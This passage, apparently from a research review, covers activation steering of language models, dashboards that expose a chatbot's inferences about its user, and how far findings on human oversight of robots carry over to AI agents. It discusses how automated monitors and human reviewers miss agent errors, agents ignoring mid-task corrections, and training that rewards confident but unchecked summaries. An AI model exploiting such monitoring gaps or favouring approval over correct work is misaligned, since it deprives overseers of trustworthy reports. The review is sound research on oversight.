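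Eight tutors are too few for firm conclusions, and they had only about three weeks with the new interface, at the busiest time of the semester. In their questionnaire answers, seven of the eight felt more competent at the task after the changes, but all except one rated it as no more sociable than before, or less so, even though they had praised the sharing page. The researchers suggest that the page made tutors more aware of the contact they were missing.

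The study also didn't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the tutors caught. Letting them choose the most interesting conversations made the work more bearable, but it could lead them to skip dull ones that contained errors. To find out, someone would need to check a random sample of the conversations that no tutor chose.

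## How far the findings carry over to language models

The experiments on steering a running controller mostly used robots and cars, while the research on language models is mostly about checking the models' work. In a few studies, people steered language models directly, with ordinary prompts or by changing the network's internal values. None of those people were steering an agent as it ran commands, so the results show more about what people can express than about whether they could prevent harm.

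### Adding a direction to a language model

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that its layers revise one after another. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to these numbers at one or more layers while the model writes. It usually shifts a whole layer, whereas Policy Dissection overwrites a few chosen units in a driving network.

Suppose a layer held only two numbers, which average (3, 3) when the model handles formal text and (1.5, 1) when it handles informal text. The difference is (1.5, 2), which has a length of 2.5. Dividing by that length gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the direction for formality. If the layer's values are *h* = (2, 1) while the model writes a sentence, steering with a strength α of 2 gives

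*h*′ = *h* + α*v* = (2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)

The position along the formality direction, *h* · *v*, rises from 2 to 4, but the first number in *h* also rises, from 2 to 3.2. If that number affects the length of the answer, the text becomes longer as well as more formal.

Engineers usually decide what they want to control and then look for its direction. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, instead start from the ways in which a model's own drafts differ. Their software works as follows:

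1. The writer enters a prompt, and a small language model writes 30 drafts.
2. For each draft, the software averages the values at one layer over all the tokens, so that each draft becomes a single point.
3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the 30 points are most spread out, then the next two such directions at right angles to it.
4. A second language model reads drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a short label, such as "formality" or "urgency". It also decides which end has more of that quality.
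5. The software removes near-duplicate labels and shows the rest as sliders, with sample text from each end.

Moving the sliders changes the layer's values at every token to

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ Σ αₖ*v*ₖ

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h* and αₖ, the setting of slider *k*, runs from −1.5 to 1.5. At the end of its range, a single slider adds a vector one and a half times as long as *h* itself. Writers can also type the name of a missing quality, and the software builds a slider for it from contrasting examples.

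Sixteen regular users of AI writing tools revised the same five drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. Half of them used the sliders first.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per draft | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding and finished faster with them, even though the software took about 15 seconds to respond to a new setting. They spent only about 16 minutes in total on the slider tasks, so sliders seem easy to learn. However, they judged their own success, and nobody independently compared the quality of the drafts.

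The sliders took less effort than typing, but they did not clearly make people feel more in control. Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typing, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. Several wanted both, which the full system allows, but Mallavarapu and Gu had asked them to rely on the sliders in the slider condition.

### Showing people what the model has inferred

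Internal values can also help people audit a model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displayed these guesses during the conversation. Users could hold any of them at a chosen value and have the chatbot answer again.

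Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

Nearly half the participants discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days when the participant set socioeconomic status to low. Neither answer alone would have revealed the bias. The dashboard is therefore useful for auditing, at least when people can ask the same question twice. But forcing a setting to its extreme may exaggerate what the chatbot would do for an actual user.

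The best direction for reading a characteristic was also not the best for changing it, so in language models, as in robot controllers, a good display of a variable doesn't guarantee a good control for it. The probe that the researchers trained to read gender was right 94% of the time, but steering with it changed answers as intended on only 80% of test questions. A second probe read gender with 91% accuracy, and steering with it worked on 93% of the questions.

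The dashboard could also mislead people about the chatbot's reliability. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were correct, but a correct guess about someone's age is weak evidence that the chatbot's travel advice is right.

### Reaching a chosen output

A model may be able to produce what a person wants without that person being able to get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two problems. If the ideal picture is worth 10 to someone, the best picture the model can make is worth 9, and the person ends up with one worth 5, the total shortfall is

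10 − 5 = (10 − 9) + (9 − 5)

The first gap, of 1, comes from the model's limitations. The second, of 4, comes from a failure of steering, and a more capable model won't necessarily reduce it.

To measure the steering gap alone, the researchers had each model generate a picture and asked people to reproduce it with that model, so every target was one the model could produce. Across ten image models, 277 people made five attempts at each target. Independent judges found 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

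Some of that improvement was luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or the resulting picture. With the same number of attempts, these rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement people made between their first and best pictures.

People also struggled to steer language models. In a smaller test, 62 people tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline to match a target version. Judges were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the results didn't reliably improve over five attempts. The task was harder than ordinary use because participants couldn't type words that appeared only in the target. Models are now far stronger than the ones tested, so the 17% is out of date, but people still have to work out what to ask for.

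In another experiment with 500 people, some typed new prompts while others repeatedly chose between the current picture and two variations of it. When a reinforcement learning algorithm decided how large the variations should be, the pictures moved more than twice as far towards the target as they did with typing. Choosing suits pictures because people can compare them at a glance, but someone choosing between two database commands would have to understand both.

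### Whether internal controls go beyond words

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under some assumptions about the network, that adding a steering vector to a model's activations almost surely moves the model to an internal state that no prompt produces. The proof starts from the fact that prompts form a countable set, so they can reach only countably many states, which is almost none of the continuous space of possible states. Even if someone chooses a vector to match a prompt's state at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

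The theorem doesn't prove that steering can produce text that no prompt could, because two internal states can differ in the tenth decimal place and still lead to the same word. It leaves open whether a person can use steering to get useful behaviour that they couldn't request in words, which is the question that matters for oversight.

DimSteer's results suggest that its sliders mainly help people discover what they want. Fifteen of the 16 participants disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. Each slider has a short label, so someone who had already thought of "formality" could have typed it. Software can also suggest such qualities without looking inside the model. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people the slider labels alongside suggestions from an ordinary chatbot, and this group judged 81% of the labels and 84% of the chatbot's suggestions useful. More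 of the slider labels were both useful and unanticipated (29% against 17%), but this small test compared only the labels, not working controls.

Sliders may have a clearer advantage when the preference is a matter of degree. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025), 14 people planned things like gifts and holidays with a chatbot. One version had a slider, for example from budget to luxury, and another inferred the setting from people's choices between pairs of answers. People's stated preferences correlated with the chatbot's answers at 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the paired choices and 0.11 with typing alone. Yet people reported no significant difference in satisfaction or control.

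The 0.59 may also overstate how well the paired choices worked. In that version, steering strength had almost no correlation with what the chatbot recommended, partly because people fell back on words to correct bad settings. For one participant, the software settled on a strong preference for cheap gifts, and the participant had to keep asking for luxury ones.

Prompting also works better than activation steering for complicated requests. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a steering method that imitates the internal effect of a prompt. It outperformed other kinds of activation steering but did worse than ordinary prompting on complex instructions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering matched prompting at giving a model a personality but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. The steered text was also less relevant (44 against about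 80 for prompting) and less coherent (49 against 88).

### Side effects

In the two-number example, making the text more formal also made it longer. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects like this among 67 behaviours in three small language models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others, but most of these changes were modest, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

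They were also hard to predict from the vectors. In the example, a push towards formality affects length exactly as much as an equal push towards length affects formality, because both effects depend on the overlap between the two directions. But in real models, when two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

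An engineer therefore can't show that a control is safe by checking that its vector points away from the one for refusing harmful requests. Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast by tracing how a push travels through later layers. For 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. It could help engineers decide what to test, but it is too unreliable to replace testing.

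*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method for finding the least disruptive change that still achieves a chosen amount of steering. This may not be enough for long conversations or for agents, which may run for hundreds of turns. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), earlier researchers had not evaluated steering over several turns, where its effects can build up.

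A writer can often see a side effect and move the slider back. Thirteen of DimSteer's 16 users opened a view that highlighted what had changed in the text. If a control made an agent slightly more likely to run dangerous commands, the user might notice nothing unusual until such a command came up.

### Six differences between robots and agents

Language model agents differ from robots in ways that affect some findings much more than others.

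| Property | Finding from robots and vehicles | For language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People often respond too late | Weakens when the agent waits |
| Ability to pause | Stopping can be dangerous, and new instructions often fail halfway | Reverses for most stops, but holds for new instructions |
| Reversibility | A late correction can't undo the damage | Weakens for files, holds for messages and payments |
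| Size of the action space | A few keys can correct many failures | Weakens, except for a stop command |
| Visibility of errors | Many failures are visible as they happen | Often reverses |
| Explaining and asking | Good explanations can be wrong, and a controller may not know when to ask | Holds |

An agent can wait overnight for an answer, so a driver's reaction time is a poor guide to how well someone will review a command. But the person's workload still limits how many agents they can supervise. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its output takes 10 minutes to review, the fan-out formula gives 20/10 + 1, or three agents. If a faster agent does the same work in five minutes, the limit falls to 1.5. Beyond that limit, agents have to wait for review, which gives the reviewer a reason to hurry.

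Some agents can't wait for an operator's decision. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate work to one another, events speed up and operators have less time to intervene. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) recommend one compromise for AI in general, which is to let software handle routine decisions alone and leave high-risk ones to people. This works only if the software correctly identifies the high-risk decisions.

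**Ability to pause.** A walking robot may fall if it stops on a slope, but an agent that stops between commands usually leaves everything as it was, with exceptions such as a half-finished change to a database. Redirecting an agent is harder than stopping it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents partway through 165 tasks with information they needed to finish correctly. When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 55% of tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message.

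The agent often used the correction but still failed nearly half of the tasks. Some of those tasks may have been too hard for it even without an interruption. Newer language models probably do better, but robot arms also have trouble when they get a new instruction halfway through a task.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed the details of mathematics and programming problems while models were working on them. Performance fell by up to 60% when the change came late. In most of the errors they examined, the model did not accept and use the new information. Adding brief guidance solved this on easier mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder ones. Telling a model to hurry also caused errors, because some models abandoned their reasoning and gave a wrong answer at once.

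**Reversibility.** *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore. Reading a file needs no undoing, and software can restore a deleted file if it kept a copy, but it can't make someone forget an email. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rewinding the conversation doesn't reverse changes to files. The software also has to save the computer's state and remove the abandoned steps from any memory the agent might reload.

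Tools for undoing an agent's actions exist but are uncommon. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a record of what went wrong so that the agent can try something else. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works on agents, and ways to undo effects on the outside world were even rarer. Missed errors should therefore do less lasting damage with agents than with cars, but only where someone has built a way to undo them.

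**Size of the action space.** A stop command can be used in any situation for an agent, as a brake key can for a car, but stopping doesn't complete the task, and no small set of keys could specify what the agent should do instead. Vafa and colleagues found some direct evidence that a wider range of outputs makes steering harder. When they restricted an image model to fewer possible pictures, people steered it closer to their targets, but it could produce fewer of the pictures people might want. Limiting an agent to a few tools should involve a similar trade-off.

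Errors can be harder to see in a language model's work than in a robot's. An observer can see that a robot has dropped a cup, but a program that ignores refunds may look finished and pass its tests. Text stays on the screen, so people are less likely to miss an error by glancing away. They are more likely to look at it without recognising it, as they did with most of the silent defects in agents' code. Detection rates from robot studies therefore probably overstate how often people would notice errors by agents doing complicated work.

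Language model agents can answer questions in words, which most robots can't. This makes it easier for a person to resolve an ambiguity the agent has raised, but it doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood the task without noticing. A fluent answer also doesn't show what caused an action. People liked incorrect explanations of simulated robots about as much as correct ones, and there is little reason to expect them to be harder to fool when the agent writes its own explanations.

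### The case for transfer

The best argument for applying the older findings to language models is that many of them are about people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. This extends Bainbridge's argument about operators of industrial plants, which doesn't depend on whether the machine does physical work or writes text.

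Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge did not consider. Developers may treat people's approvals as evidence of success when they train the next model. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without checking them, training could favour confident summaries over correct work, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. The researchers present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

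They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. That is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Much of the evidence for lasting harm to people's skills comes from self-reports and from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The evidence that people miss errors is much stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents makes them steadily worse at it.

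Some remedies from human factors may work better with agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention. Bainbridge opposed making a live plant fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. With an agent, software can show reviewers a fake command and discard it, so the test endangers nothing. Employers could also watch for reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same, although this would mean monitoring their staff, who might then leave each request open longer without reading it.

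### The case against transfer

Other features of agents have no equivalent in a car, where a driver can't replay the last five seconds before deciding whether to brake. Software can hold an action until someone approves it, keep a complete record of what led up to it, or try it first on a copy of the system. Several people can also review the same command independently.

Software can also monitor other software, and boredom doesn't affect its performance. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the human testers approved. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. Findings about tired human observers matter less if software does most of the monitoring.

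Extra checks help most when they miss different errors. If one check misses 20% of errors and a second, unrelated check also misses 20%, only 4% get past both. If the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, 10% get past both. Checks built from similar language models may well miss the same errors. Someone also has to notice when the checks stop working, which again means watching for something rare.

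People who could take several minutes to check agents' finished work still accepted many wrong answers, so having more time doesn't make their judgement reliable. There is a convincing case that findings about reaction times and emergency control don't carry over to language models. The case is therefore much weaker for findings about recognising errors, keeping skills and deciding how far to trust a system.

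### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models fall between other learned controllers and language models. They take written instructions, and many were developed from language models, so some steering methods work on both them and language models. Token Steering, for instance, is possible because the robot's controller generates movements one token at a time. Vision-language-action models also share a weakness with language models, which is that a new instruction may not change what they are already doing.

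Their mistakes, however, have physical consequences. A robot arm can usually hold still over a table while someone decides what to do, but not while it is pouring hot coffee. It can undo some mistakes, such as moving the wrong block, but not others, such as breaking a glass. People can see many of its errors, though perhaps too late, and a model that outputs only movements can't answer questions about them.

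Automatically adjusting the strength of steering may work better for these robots than for language models. When steering pushed a simulated arm too high, software could measure the arm's height at every step and reduce the push, so an operator would only have to set the height. No comparable instrument exists for thoroughness or honesty in text. Ong and colleagues used another language model to score such qualities, which is slower than reading a sensor and can itself be wrong. A language model's user may therefore have to judge the strength of steering by reading the output.
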